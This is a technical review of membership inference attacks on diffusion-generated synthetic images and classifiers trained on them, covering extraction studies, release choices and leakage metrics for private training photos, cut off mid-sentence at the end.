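# Membership inference from diffusion-generated images: measuring what synthetic pictures reveal about private training photos

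## How a generated image can give away a training photo

Membership inference is the task of deciding whether a given photo was in the data used to train or fine-tune a model. It matters for image generators because people often share synthetic pictures in place of private photos. For example, a skin clinic that is not allowed to publish its several hundred patient photographs might fine-tune a public image generator on them (train it a little further), generate a few thousand pictures of new lesions, and put those online for other researchers. A phone user does the same on a smaller scale with an app that learns a child's face from five snapshots and generates portraits to post. An outsider who already has a particular photo, such as one of a patient's arm, may be able to work out from the published images alone whether that photo was in the clinic's training set. If the clinic photographs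 only cancers, finding that the photo was in the set reveals the patient's diagnosis.

*SoK* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a case close to the clinic's. The researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5, an open image generator, on part of a public collection of 924 images of three skin cancers, then made three synthetic images for each real one. Their attacker had the synthetic images and some photos already known to be inside or outside the training set. At a setting that wrongly flagged 1% of non-members (comparable photos outside the training set), the attack correctly flagged 7.9% of members (photos inside it), compared with the 1% expected from guessing. The synthetic images therefore did leak information about membership, though the attack missed more than nine in ten members.

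### Learning to remove noise

The generator in both cases is a diffusion model, a neural network that makes pictures by removing noise. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, gave the standard recipe. Take a training photo $x_0$, pick a timestep $t$ at random between 1 and $T$ (they used $T = 1000$), draw Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ of the same size as the photo, and mix the two:

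$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as $t$ grows, so $x_1$ looks like the photo and $x_T$ looks like static. The network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives the noisy photo and the timestep and predicts the noise. Training adjusts its weights $\theta$ to shrink the squared error:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,x_0,\,\epsilon}\left[\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\|^2\,\right]$$

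To make a new picture, start from pure noise $x_T$ and step down from $t = T$ to $t = 1$:

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\right) + \sigma_t z$$

Here $\alpha_t$ is the single-step factor ($\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of these factors up to $t$), $z$ is fresh noise, and $\sigma_t$ sets how much of it to add back; the last step adds none. Each step removes a little of the predicted noise. Apart from the random numbers, everything in the finished picture comes from the network's weights, which were learned from the training photos.

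Running a thousand steps on every pixel is slow. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, therefore put an encoder in front, which compresses the photo $x$ to a smaller array $z = \mathcal{E}(x)$. Diffusion happens on $z$, and a decoder turns the result back into a picture. They also let a prompt steer the process. A text encoder $\tau_\theta$ turns the prompt $y$ into vectors, and cross-attention layers let each part of the image draw on the words that bear on it. The loss keeps its shape:

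$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau_\theta(y))\|^2\,\right]$$

Stable Diffusion generates images from text prompts, so someone who can guess the caption of a private training photo can use it as a prompt to steer the model towards that photo. Medical captions are easy to guess. In the skin-cancer experiment, they were just disease names.

Generation can also start from an existing picture. *SDEdit* (2021) adds noise to the picture up to a chosen time $t_0$, which sets the image-to-image strength, and denoises from there. At low strength the result stays close to the original, at higher strength it keeps less, and at the extreme the method becomes ordinary generation. If a clinic redraws its patients' photos this way, part of each photo passes directly into the output. This gives the photos a second route into the released images, even if the clinic never fine-tunes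 a model.

### Three ways to fine-tune

The common fine-tuning methods differ in how much of the generator the private photos can change. LoRA freezes the original weight matrices and trains a small addition to each, so that $W$ becomes $W + BA$. The rank, which is the inner dimension of $B$ and $A$, limits how much the addition can hold. *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (2026) cites earlier evidence that memorisation, the reproduction of training images or near-identical variants, increases with rank.

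DreamBooth typically retrains the whole denoising network and the text encoder. According to *DreamBooth* (2022), three to five photos of a subject are enough to bind it to a unique identifier, a made-up word usually written [V]. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) gives the loss:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c_{\text{subj}})\|^2 + \lambda\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z'_t, t, c_{\text{prior}})\|^2\,\right]$$

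The first term fits the user's photos under a prompt such as "a [V] cat". The second, with weight $\lambda$, fits pictures of ordinary cats that the model itself made, and is meant to stop the model from overfitting to the user's few photos and losing its variety. The second term is not a privacy safeguard, since the first still rewards a close fit to the same five photos.

Textual inversion keeps the generator's weights fixed and searches for a new text embedding, a vector standing in for a word, that makes the generator produce the subject. A vector can store far less detail about any one photo than a retrained network can.

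### The membership inference game

Security researchers make "leak" precise through a game between a challenger, who trains the generator, and an attacker.

1. The challenger takes a set of photos $D$ and one more photo $x$, and tosses a fair coin $b$.
2. If $b = 1$, the challenger trains the generator on $D$ together with $x$. If $b = 0$, on $D$ alone.
3. The challenger generates pictures $S = (s_1, \dots, s_m)$ and hands the attacker $S$, $x$ and any auxiliary data that the rules allow.
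4. The attacker guesses the coin, and wins if the guess equals $b$.

An attacker who ignores $S$ wins half the time. If an attacker reliably wins more often than that, the pictures reveal information about $x$.

Matsumoto, Miura and Yanai (2023), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Diffusion Models*, use a variant in which the training set stays fixed and the coin decides whether $x$ comes from inside or outside it. This takes much less computation, because one trained generator can be used to test thousands of photos. However, members and non-members are now different photos, and if they also differ in some other way, such as the camera used, that difference can look like leakage.

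Step 3 also depends on the attacker's access. In an image-only attack, the attacker sees only a fixed set of released pictures. In a query attack, the attacker can ask the generator for more, and in an internal-access attack, the attacker can use the generator's losses, gradients or intermediate steps. *Responsible Diffusion* (Wei, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes the attacker who sees only finished images as facing the hardest and most realistic setting. That setting is usually called "black-box", but the term covers both attackers who can keep asking for pictures and those who have only a fixed set, a difference that matters a good deal to the clinic.

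In principle the best attacker compares how probable $S$ is under the two results of the coin. Write $p_1$ for the distribution of pictures from the generator trained with $x$, and $p_0$ for the one trained without. If training itself involved no randomness, the comparison would reduce to a sum over the released pictures:

$$\Lambda = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \log \frac{p_1(s_i)}{p_0(s_i)}$$

The attacker guesses $b = 1$ when $\Lambda$ is positive. One picture usually contributes very little to $\Lambda$, but the average contribution is above zero when $x$ was in the set, so ten thousand pictures can reveal that $x$ was included even when ten are too few. Real attackers cannot compute $p_1$ or $p_0$, so they use substitutes. Chung and colleagues, for instance, measured how similar $x$ was to the closest released pictures.

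### Why the pictures carry a signal

The two distributions differ because only members contribute to the training loss. Each update lowers the error on noisy versions of these photos, so the network ends up denoising them somewhat better than other photos. If $x$ is a member, a partly denoised picture that resembles a noisy version of $x$ therefore tends to resolve towards $x$ during generation. As a result, the model generates more pictures close to $x$ than it would if $x$ had been left out of training.

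The extreme case has an exact solution. A network that minimised the loss perfectly on $n$ photos would, at each timestep, reproduce the distribution

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathcal{N}\left(x_t;\ \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0^{(i)},\ (1-\bar\alpha_t)I\right),$$

which is one blob of probability around each (dimmed) training photo. As the noise goes to zero the blobs shrink to points, and the only pictures left to generate are the training photos themselves. Real networks stop short of this, because their size is finite and training ends, and they settle on something smoother. A fine-tuned generator sits somewhere between a model of skin lesions in general and a machine for replaying the clinic's files.

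A diffusion model that closely replays its training photos produces near-copies, which anyone who holds the original can recognise. When the model replays them less closely, there may be no single picture that looks like a given training photo $x$. The released pictures then fall near $x$ slightly more often than near comparable photos from outside the training set, and only a statistical test over many pictures can detect this difference.

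### The 2023 extraction study

Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023) gave the best-known demonstration of copying in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*. They picked the 350,000 most heavily duplicated images in Stable Diffusion's training set of 160 million, used their captions as prompts, and generated 500 pictures for each. Ordinary prompts give a different picture every time, so they looked for prompts where at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical. They found 107 near-copies of training images, 58% of which were photographs with a recognisable person as the main subject. Most of the originals appeared at least a hundred times in the training data, though the search had targeted duplicated images. Imagen, a larger unreleased model from Google, reproduced 23 training images from only 1,000 prompts. It also reproduced another three that had no duplicates in its training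 data.

They then trained hundreds of small diffusion models on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 tiny pictures. A million images generated by 16 of these models included copies of 1,280 training images, about 2.5% of the set. A membership test with access to the internals of the same kind of model identified about 70% of training images at a 1% false-positive rate. Searching for copies can therefore miss most of what a generator has retained about its training set. However, the 70% figure doesn't predict how well a test would work in the clinic, because this test read the generator's loss on each photo directly and compared it with losses from other models trained for the purpose.

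Carlini and colleagues also concluded that diffusion models leak more than twice as much as generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older type of generator trained to produce images that a second network can't tell from real ones. In the closest comparison, between two ready-made models with equal image quality, they extracted 301 training images from the diffusion model and 150 from the GAN. Matsumoto and colleagues found the two types about equally resistant to attack when the training set held 12,000 images. The two teams tested different GANs, and part of the disagreement probably comes from their attacks. Matsumoto's team used a simple threshold on the loss. On Carlini's models, that method reached an AUC (the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member) of 0.613, compared with 0.982 for a stronger test.

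### Small sets, duplicates and odd photos

Later work has explained much of when copying begins. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained networks on between 128 and 32,768 small grey-scale faces and checked for copies during training. The networks produced good faces after about 100,000 steps, regardless of the size of the training set. Copies began to appear later, after roughly 300 steps per training photo, or about 150,000 steps for 512 photos and 5 million for 16,384. A generator trained on few photos therefore starts copying them soon after it starts producing good images.

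Larger training sets still delayed copying when every step used the whole set, so that each model had processed each photo equally often. Repetition therefore does not explain the delay. Bonnaire and colleagues attribute it to networks learning smooth functions first, since the function that fits every photo exactly becomes more jagged as photos are added. They also saw the loss on training faces drop below the loss on unseen faces well before any copies appeared, so the training photos have a weaker influence on the model before it visibly copies them. Their step counts will not apply to a clinic that starts from a pretrained generator, but larger training sets should still delay copying there.

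Fine-tuning sets are nearly always small, so each image has a large effect on training. In a set of five snapshots, each supplies a fifth of the loss on the user's own photos, compared with almost none for each of the 160 million images used to train Stable Diffusion. *Noise as a Probe* (2026) calls fine-tuned models highly vulnerable for this reason. Matsumoto and colleagues found that an image-only attack did no better than guessing when the model was trained on 12,000 CIFAR-10 images, with an AUC of 0.503, but reached 0.931 when it was trained on 600. Clinical datasets are often closer to the smaller size. *Conditional Latent Diffusion for Synthetic Brain MRI in Alzheimer’s Disease* (Fallah and Herzog, 2026) used scans from 295 participants. Fine-tuning less can reduce the risk, but it also lowers image quality. *MemControl* (2024) describes this trade-off for medical images, where a general-purpose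 generator without fine-tuning may not copy any patient's scan but produces poor scans.

Copying in medical generators can be extensive. Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues (2024), in *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data*, trained models on sets of 242 to 10,000 scans and generated as many synthetic scans as there were real ones. On average, 37.2% of the training scans were copied, and 68.7% of the synthetic scans were copies of a training scan. These figures depend on how similar two scans must be to count as copies. Dar's team set the threshold so that 5% of training scans would count as "copied" by a real scan from a separate validation set. In two of the four datasets, the validation set was about a quarter the size of the synthetic one, which gave the synthetic scans more chances at a close match and probably inflated the count. In the other two, the sizes were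 equal, and between 25% and 33% of training scans were still copied. *MemControl* points out that an attacker with partial information about a patient could link a copied scan to that person, using software that recognises two images of the same patient.

Duplicate photos are a risk even in a large training set. *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (2025) finds that a model tends to memorise duplicated images while generalising normally on the rest, and a burst of near-identical phone snapshots may act like duplicates. A generated image can also copy only part of a training photo. *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* distinguishes global memorisation from local memorisation, which is harder to detect and might here involve a tattoo beside the lesion. Extraction has also become easier since 2023, when it relied on known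 captions or a searchable training set. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) finds candidate copies just by partially adding noise to a sample and then denoising it. This still requires running the generator, which the clinic has not released.

It is now less clear which photos are most exposed. Carlini and colleagues found outliers easier to attack than typical images, but the margin on CIFAR-10 was small, 95.6% against 94.1%. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) argues for the opposite tendency. Until someone reconciles the two, a clinic has no good reason to assume that photos of ordinary-looking patients are safer.

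## Deciding what is released, to whom, and whose membership is at stake

In the scheme of Chung and colleagues, a clinic that has fine-tuned a generator on patient photos can release the generator itself, a fixed set of synthetic images, or a classifier trained on those images, such as a program that sorts skin lesions into three types of cancer. What it releases determines which membership tests an outsider can run, so the clinic has to choose before measuring anything.

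### What each release lets an attacker do

Releasing the generator reveals the most about its training photos, because anyone who downloads the weights can run an internal-access attack, such as measuring the network's denoising error on a candidate photo. These attacks are still improving. In *Probing Local Conditional Fit for Diffusion Model Membership Inference*, Cha, Murata and colleagues (2026) compare the network's noise prediction under the photo's own caption with its predictions under other captions, and check whether a small move towards the alternatives would lower the error. For members, the error has less room to fall. The test picked out members early in fine-tuning, when the plain denoising error was still close to useless.

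The clinic could instead keep the weights on its own server and let people request images. This rules out internal-access attacks but not query attacks. An attacker can, for instance, use the candidate photo's caption to request as many pictures as the server allows and compare them with the photo.

Chung and colleagues find that only two kinds of test remain possible when the attacker has just a fixed set of released images. One trains a program to tell members from non-members, using the released images as stand-ins for members if the attacker has no real members. The other estimates how densely the released images cluster around the candidate photo, by counting those within a certain distance or measuring the distance to the nearest one.

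A classifier trained only on synthetic images can still leak information about the private photos. If the synthetic images carry details of those photos, the classifier learns the details and may diagnose a member's photo more confidently than a comparable stranger's. The attacker submits the candidate photo and checks the classifier's confidence, or its loss if the attacker knows the correct diagnosis. Some attacks need only the predicted label, but take multiple queries. Stronger attacks use shadow models, imitations of the released classifier that the attacker trains with and without particular photos to learn what difference including them makes. If the clinic publishes the classifier's weights, the attacker can also use its gradients.

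Someone who has the generator can make images, and someone who has labelled images can train a classifier. Each step can lose information about the private photos but can't add any, as long as neither step uses those photos again. The best possible attack on the classifier therefore can't beat the best possible attack on the images. Real attacks fall short of the best possible, so a measured attack on the classifier can still score higher than one on the images.

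### What the attacker already knows

Beyond the candidate photo itself, Chung and colleagues distinguish three levels of auxiliary data.

The weakest attacker has no real photos other than the candidate photo being tested. *When Privacy Isn't Synthetic* (2025) studies an attacker who can only sample synthetic outputs, and reports that a simple cluster analysis of them can expose sensitive information. However, a released image may look close to the candidate photo, and without other real photos it is hard to judge how close a non-member would typically come.

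At the middle level, the attacker has similar photos from outside the training set, such as a public skin-lesion collection. The attacker can use them to see how close non-members usually come and to train shadow models. *Noise as a Probe* points out that such attacks depend heavily on the quality of the outside photos, and that the shadow models take a lot of computation.

At the highest level, the attacker knows some members and some non-members and can tune the attack on these real examples before applying it to anyone else.

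The middle level is the realistic one for most photo collections, because lesion photos and faces are easy to find online. An attacker who knows some members is less common but plausible. A former employee may remember some of the clinic's patients, and relatives may have received two of the five snapshots used to train a portrait app. The highest level is the right choice for a cautious test. Chung and colleagues use it in their experiments, and it requires no extra information from an owner, who already knows who the members are. The score must exclude the members used to tune the attack. If the score is high, the owner can repeat the test at the middle level to estimate what an ordinary outsider could do.

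The risk also depends on who receives the images. A clinic that shares them with one partner hospital under contract faces fewer potential attackers than one that posts them online, but the partner is more likely to know some members, because it may have treated the same patients. The clinic can't recall publicly released copies when someone invents a better attack.

### One photo, one person or a whole dataset

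Most membership tests check whether one exact photo was in the training set, but a patient usually cares whether any photo of them was. Suppose the clinic trained a model on three photos of a patient's arm and an insurer holds a fourth. In a photo-level test the fourth photo is a non-member, so flagging it counts as a false alarm, even though the flag correctly reveals that the patient was in the set. A person-level test has to put all photos of a person on the same side of the member/non-member split and score people instead of photos.

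Several photos of one person also give the attacker more evidence. Chung and colleagues' face experiments used 2,000 photos of 250 people, eight of each, and scored them photo by photo. Take an attack with a photo-level AUC of 0.60, and suppose an attacker averages its scores over eight photos of the same person. If the scores were independent and followed normal distributions, the AUC would rise to

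$$\Phi\left(\sqrt{8}\;\Phi^{-1}(0.60)\right) \approx 0.76,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Photos of one person resemble each other, so the real gain would be smaller, but a photo-level score can still understate the risk to people who appear often.

The unit can also be a whole dataset. A photo agency that suspects a company of training on its archive would naturally choose this unit, which is often easier to test because weak evidence from thousands of photos adds up. *GenAI Confessions* (2025) notes that some earlier methods work only on whole datasets, not on single images.

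Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026), in *Have I Seen You?*, tested whether a face recogniser gives away the dataset behind it. They trained 11 recognisers, each on a different synthetic face dataset. A recogniser turns every face into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that different people end up far apart, and it should do this best for the faces it trained on. For each candidate dataset, the attack averages the embeddings of 500 people into a centre and measures how similar another 500 people are to that centre, on average. It then compares this similarity $x_t$ with those of the other datasets:

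$$z_t = \frac{0.6745\,(x_t - \text{median})}{\text{MAD}}$$

MAD is the median distance of the other datasets' values from their median. The dataset with the lowest $z_t$ is most likely the training set. The attacker only needs to submit faces and read the embeddings.

The attack identified the synthetic training set in all 11 cases. Borsukiewicz and colleagues then used the same scores to look for the real photos that had trained the generator. Among seven real datasets, a true source had the lowest score in six of 11 cases (54.5%). This second result is weak evidence, because always guessing FFHQ, a popular collection of faces, would have been right more often. Seven of the 11 generators had trained at least partly on it. The true sources did score lower on average than the other real datasets, which suggests that some trace of them survives.

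Knowing the dataset doesn't by itself expose anyone. Borsukiewicz and colleagues suggest combining their attack with an earlier method that searches for real faces unusually similar to synthetic ones. With both, an attacker could trace a deployed recogniser back to real people.

### Releasing images compared with releasing a classifier

Chung and colleagues attacked both kinds of release, using similarity to the released images in one case and the classifier's loss in the other. As in the skin-cancer test, their main measure was the share of members caught at a 1% false-positive rate (TPR at 1% FPR). For generators fine-tuned with LoRA on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, they caught 8.7% of members from the images and 1.2% from the classifier, barely above the 1% expected from guessing. For chest X-rays, they caught more members from the classifier (40.6%) than from the images (15.3%).

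They attribute the reversal to visual diversity. Faces differ in many ways, so a synthetic face that reproduces one training face's features is much closer to that face than to any other. Chest X-rays look much alike, so a synthetic X-ray is fairly close to most real ones, whether or not they were in the training set, and similarity is a poor guide to membership. The attack on the classifier relies on how well the classifier fits the patient's diagnosis, which is less obscured by the resemblance between X-rays.

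This explanation fits some of their results well. For diffusion models trained from scratch, the image attack caught between 8.9% and 25.2% of members on faces, depending on the settings, but no more than 3.1% on X-rays. It doesn't fit the LoRA figures above, where the images revealed more members for X-rays than for faces. That reversal comes from the classifier, whose leakage rose from 1.2% to 40.6%, probably because diagnosing X-rays is hard. Even a classifier trained on the real X-rays had an AUC of only 0.69 on new ones, and the same attack caught 77% of its members, so it had probably fitted its training images largely by memorising them.

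Whether the images or the classifier leaks more can also change within a dataset. At the lowest LoRA rank on faces, the classifier appeared to leak more than the images, 11.7% against 7.3%, but the classifier figure averages two runs with a spread of 10.9 points either way. AUC is usually steadier, but it can't resolve this comparison because the paper lists identical classifier AUCs for faces and skin photos at every LoRA rank, almost certainly a copying error. On X-rays, with a version of LoRA designed to resist membership attacks, the figures were 75.0% for the images and 30.6% for the classifier.

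Anyone who receives labelled synthetic X-rays can train a classifier on them and run the attack that identified 40.6% of members. The similarity attack identified only 15.3%, so it missed much of what the images contained. These figures don't support the conclusion by Chung and colleagues that sharing images may be preferable for uniform data such as X-rays. Before releasing labelled images, an owner should therefore train a classifier on them, attack both the classifier and the images, and use the higher score.

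The X-ray figures also call for caution. Attacks on classifiers trained on images from a VAE, an older type of generator that makes blurrier images, identified members with an AUC of 0.967, while the attack on the images themselves scored 0.536, close to guessing. Either the images contained a lot of membership information that the similarity-based attack missed, or members and non-members differed in some other way that the classifier could detect.

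For a given set of synthetic images, releasing only the classifier is safer in principle but less useful, because other researchers can use a lesion classifier to study only the categories it was trained on.

### How well synthetic training protects the original photos

Zhao and Zhang (2025), in *Does Training with Synthetic Data Truly Protect Privacy?*, examined the classifier release in more depth. They mislabelled 500 CIFAR-10 photos. A classifier can fit a wrong label only by memorising the photo, so these photos stand in for the most vulnerable members. Each mislabelled photo was in about half of the training sets, and the other 49,500 photos were in all of them. To decide whether a photo was a member, the attack compared the classifier's output with the outputs of shadow models trained with and without that photo. They allowed a false positive rate of only 0.1%.

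For the diffusion test, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on the private photos, redrew each photo with image-to-image generation, kept its label, and trained a classifier on the redrawn photos alone. The attack caught 12.65% of the mislabelled members, compared with 100% for a classifier trained on the originals. DP-SGD, a simpler method that limits each photo's effect on training and adds noise, reduced the figure to 0.40% at about the same accuracy (83.3% against 82.6%). It also took less than half the time of ordinary training, while the diffusion method took 385 times as long. This version of DP-SGD withstood the attack much better even though it used so little noise that its formal guarantee was worthless, with an epsilon of about 44 million.

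When Zhao and Zhang generated the images from text prompts instead of redrawing private photos, the attack did little better than guessing. This offers limited reassurance, because the test relies on a wrong label staying attached to a similar picture, which happens when a photo is redrawn but not when an image is generated from text. A correctly labelled photo might leave other traces that the test would miss.

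In two of their other experiments, which didn't use diffusion models, the look of the synthetic images was a poor guide to how many members the attack caught. In the first, they compressed a training set into a small number of synthetic images. The attack on the resulting classifier caught only 1.51% of members, yet the synthetic images looked almost the same as the private photos they had started from. An owner who published the images because of that low score would have published near-copies of the photos. In the second, a classifier trained on private photos labelled synthetic images for a new classifier to learn from. Some of these images looked nothing like the private photos, but the attack on the new classifier still caught 43.38% of members.

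In *Protecting and Preserving Protest Dynamics for Responsible Analysis*, Archbold, Hassan and colleagues (2026) replaced protest photos with images from a GAN, not a diffusion model. An attack with full access to a classifier trained on the synthetic images reached an AUC of 0.733, compared with 0.794 when the classifier was trained on the real photos.

### Mixing real and synthetic photos

Developers often add synthetic images to their real photos instead of replacing them. A classifier trained on the mix still learns from the real photos directly, and the synthetic images can make those photos easier to identify as training data. In *When T2I Synthetic Data Backfires*, Li, Kuang and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on 100 real and 400 synthetic images per class. The synthetic images came from Stable Diffusion v1.5, Flux-mini, Google's Nano Banana and OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0. They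 compared each classifier with two others trained only on real photos. One used the same 100 photos per class, and the other used enough extra real photos to match the mixed classifier's accuracy.

With 100 categories of everyday images and Stable Diffusion, the strongest attack caught 21.2% of the real members at a 0.1% false-positive rate. It caught 12.0% when the classifier trained on the same real photos alone, and 7.9% when the classifier had extra real photos. The attacker in these tests could query the classifier, had similar outside photos, and had access to the same generator.

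Li and colleagues explain the increase geometrically. Synthetic images share small artefacts of the generator that made them, so they cluster together, slightly apart from the real photos. Let $\mu_{\text{real}}$ and $\mu_{\text{syn}}$ be the average positions of a class's real and synthetic images in the feature space of a vision model $\phi$, and let $\lambda$ be the number of synthetic images per real one. The centre of the mixed class is

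$$\mu_{\text{mix}} = \frac{\mu_{\text{real}} + \lambda\,\mu_{\text{syn}}}{1+\lambda},$$

and the average squared distance of a real photo $x$ from that centre is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\phi(x)-\mu_{\text{mix}}\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\|\phi(x)-\mu_{\text{real}}\|^2 + \left(\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\right)^2\|\mu_{\text{real}}-\mu_{\text{syn}}\|^2.$$

With four synthetic images per real one, the last term is 64% of the squared gap between the two groups. The real photos become a minority at the edge of their own class. The patterns the classifier learns from the synthetic majority fit the real photos less well, so it memorises more about each one. The photos that became identifiable were mostly those already far from the centre.

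Mixing in generated images also enlarges the training set, which reduces overfitting and therefore leakage. When the generated images are close enough to the real ones, this reduction can outweigh the leakage that mixing adds. With a fine-tuned Flux-mini on ten categories, mixing lowered one attack's AUC by two percentage points compared with using the same real photos alone. Compared with real-only classifiers of equal accuracy, though, mixing increased leakage throughout the experiments. A developer who can collect more real photos may therefore protect the existing ones better by doing so than by adding generated images, but this puts more people's photos into the training set.

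The supplier of the generator can deliberately make membership easier to infer. Li and colleagues altered Stable Diffusion so that its pictures of one chosen person always included a rarely worn accessory, such as a small hat, which made that person's synthetic photos differ more from the real ones. The share of that person's real photos that the attack detected rose from 4.0% to 26.0%. The classifier was also more accurate for that person than one trained on the real photos alone, so its developer would have had little reason to suspect the generator.

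## Choosing the leakage metric and computing it

A membership attack gives each candidate photo $x$ a score $s(x)$, such as its similarity to the nearest released images, and flags the photo as a member if the score exceeds a threshold $\tau$. An owner who has run the attack has to summarize the scores in a few numbers that someone can act on, and the choice of numbers can affect whether a release looks safe.

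Suppose the clinic attacks its own synthetic images before publishing them. It scores 1,000 photos from the fine-tuning set (members) and 1,000 comparable photos that it left out (non-members). It then raises the threshold until only 10 non-members score above it, and finds that 73 members also do.

### From scores to rates

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the attack flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that it flags:

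$$\text{TPR}(\tau) = \Pr[s(x) > \tau \mid x \text{ is a member}], \qquad \text{FPR}(\tau) = \Pr[s(x) > \tau \mid x \text{ is a non-member}]$$

In the clinic's audit, the TPR is 73/1,000, or 7.3%, and the FPR is 10/1,000, or 1%. A lower threshold would raise both. Plotting the TPR against the FPR for every possible threshold gives the ROC curve. Guessing produces a diagonal line, on which the two rates are equal.

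The AUC is the area under this curve. For a random member $x_m$ and a random non-member $x_n$, with ties counting half, it equals

$$\text{AUC} = \Pr[s(x_m) > s(x_n)] + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr[s(x_m) = s(x_n)]$$

To compute it, the clinic compares every member with every non-member, a million pairs in all, and counts how often the member wins.

Balanced attack accuracy is the share of correct answers when half the candidates are members:

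$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{TPR} + 1 - \text{FPR}\right)$$

At the clinic's threshold this is 53.2%. In *DIME*, a membership test for diffusion models, Do and Alabi (2026) report the highest balanced accuracy over all thresholds and call it the attack success rate. Picking the best threshold after seeing the true membership labels slightly overstates the attack's accuracy, especially when the test set is small.

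TPR at 1% FPR comes from a single point near the left edge of the ROC curve:

$$\text{TPR at 1\% FPR} = \max\{\text{TPR}(\tau) : \text{FPR}(\tau) \le 0.01\}$$

For the clinic this is 7.3%, about seven times what guessing would achieve.

### How averages can mislead

Balanced accuracy and AUC both average over photos that the attack classifies easily and photos on which it can only guess. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien et al., 2021) illustrates the problem with two imaginary attacks. One is always right about a known 0.1% of people and guesses at random for the rest. The other is right 50.05% of the time about everyone. Both have a balanced accuracy of 50.05%, but the first exposes some people with certainty, while the second is practically useless.

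They found a real case in a classifier trained on half of CIFAR-10. The simplest attack, which flags photos with a low loss as members, had a balanced accuracy of 60%. Yet only 48% of the photos in the lowest-loss 1% were members, even though the attack ranked these as the most likely members. In the highest-loss 1%, every photo was a non-member. The attack could therefore rule out membership for some photos but could not reliably establish it, and at a 0.1% FPR it identified no members.

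The AUC has a similar weakness, because it gives as much weight to thresholds that wrongly flag most non-members as to thresholds that flag hardly any. *ImpMIA* (2025) reports two attacks on CIFAR-10 that both had an AUC of about 0.81, but one of them failed at a low FPR. To address this weakness, Carlini and colleagues recommended reporting the TPR at a low FPR, along with the full ROC curve on logarithmic axes, which make its left edge visible.

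The metrics also disagree about synthetic images. These are four of the results that Chung and colleagues obtained by attacking images made from CelebA faces:

| How the images were made | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 16 | 0.741 | 7.3% |
| Data condensation, half as many images as training photos | 0.740 | 42.9% |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 0.823 | 8.7% |
| Textual inversion, guidance 4.0 | 0.714 | 13.4% |

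Data condensation compresses a training set into fewer synthetic images without using a diffusion model. It leaked as much as LoRA at rank 16 when measured by AUC, but almost six times as much when measured by TPR at 1% FPR.

A simple model of the scores helps to explain the gap. Suppose the scores of members and non-members follow two normal curves of equal width, and let $\mu$ be the distance between their centres, measured in standard deviations. Then, with $\Phi$ again the cumulative normal distribution,

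$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\left(\mu/\sqrt{2}\right), \qquad \text{TPR} = \Phi\left(\mu + \Phi^{-1}(\text{FPR})\right).$$

An AUC of 0.741 corresponds to $\mu \approx 0.91$, which predicts a TPR of 7.9% at 1% FPR. The measured 7.3% is close, so the LoRA result looks like a modest shift in scores across members generally.

The condensation result looks quite different, with some people almost fully exposed and others hardly at all. If an attack identified 42.9% of members outright and guessed about the rest, its AUC would be $0.429 + 0.571 \times 0.5 \approx 0.71$, not far from the measured 0.740. The TPR also rose with the number of condensed images, reaching 86.5% with nine for every ten training photos. This would make sense if each condensed image stayed close to one real photo, as the condensed images in Zhao and Zhang's experiment did.

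In the other two rows, textual inversion with guidance (how closely the generator follows the prompt) set to 4.0 had a lower AUC than LoRA at rank 256 but a higher TPR at 1% FPR. This pair is weaker evidence because the paper's AUC for textual inversion is exactly 0.040 higher on faces than on skin lesions at all five guidance settings, which separate experiments would almost never produce.

TPR at 1% FPR does not capture a weak signal spread over many photos, though an attacker can combine such a signal across several photos of one person or across a whole archive. It is also a poor fit when missing a member is worse than raising a false alarm, as for a photo agency trying to find every one of its pictures in a training set. For such cases, *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) proposes fixing a low false-negative rate (the share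 of members missed) and reporting the share of non-members that the attack correctly identifies.

*LeakBoost* (2026) adds the partial AUC, the area under only the low-FPR part of the ROC curve. This measure still focuses on confident membership predictions, but it is steadier than a single point on the curve because it uses more than one threshold.

Commercial grades can be harder to interpret. *Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (Steier, Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme from the synthetic-data company Gretel, mainly for tables of data. The grade is generally "Excellent" when an attack's accuracy and precision (the share of flagged records that really are members) are both below 0.5, and "Poor" when both reach 0.8. The clinic's audit has a precision of 0.88 but an accuracy of only 0.53, so it would not be graded "Poor". The overall grade also averages many simulated attacks,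 so weak attacks can dilute the effect of a strong one.

### How likely a flagged photo is to be a member

A person whose photo the attack flags will want to know how much the flag proves. Neither the TPR nor the FPR answers this alone, because the answer also depends on how many of the attacker's candidates were members to begin with. If that share is $\pi$, Bayes' rule gives

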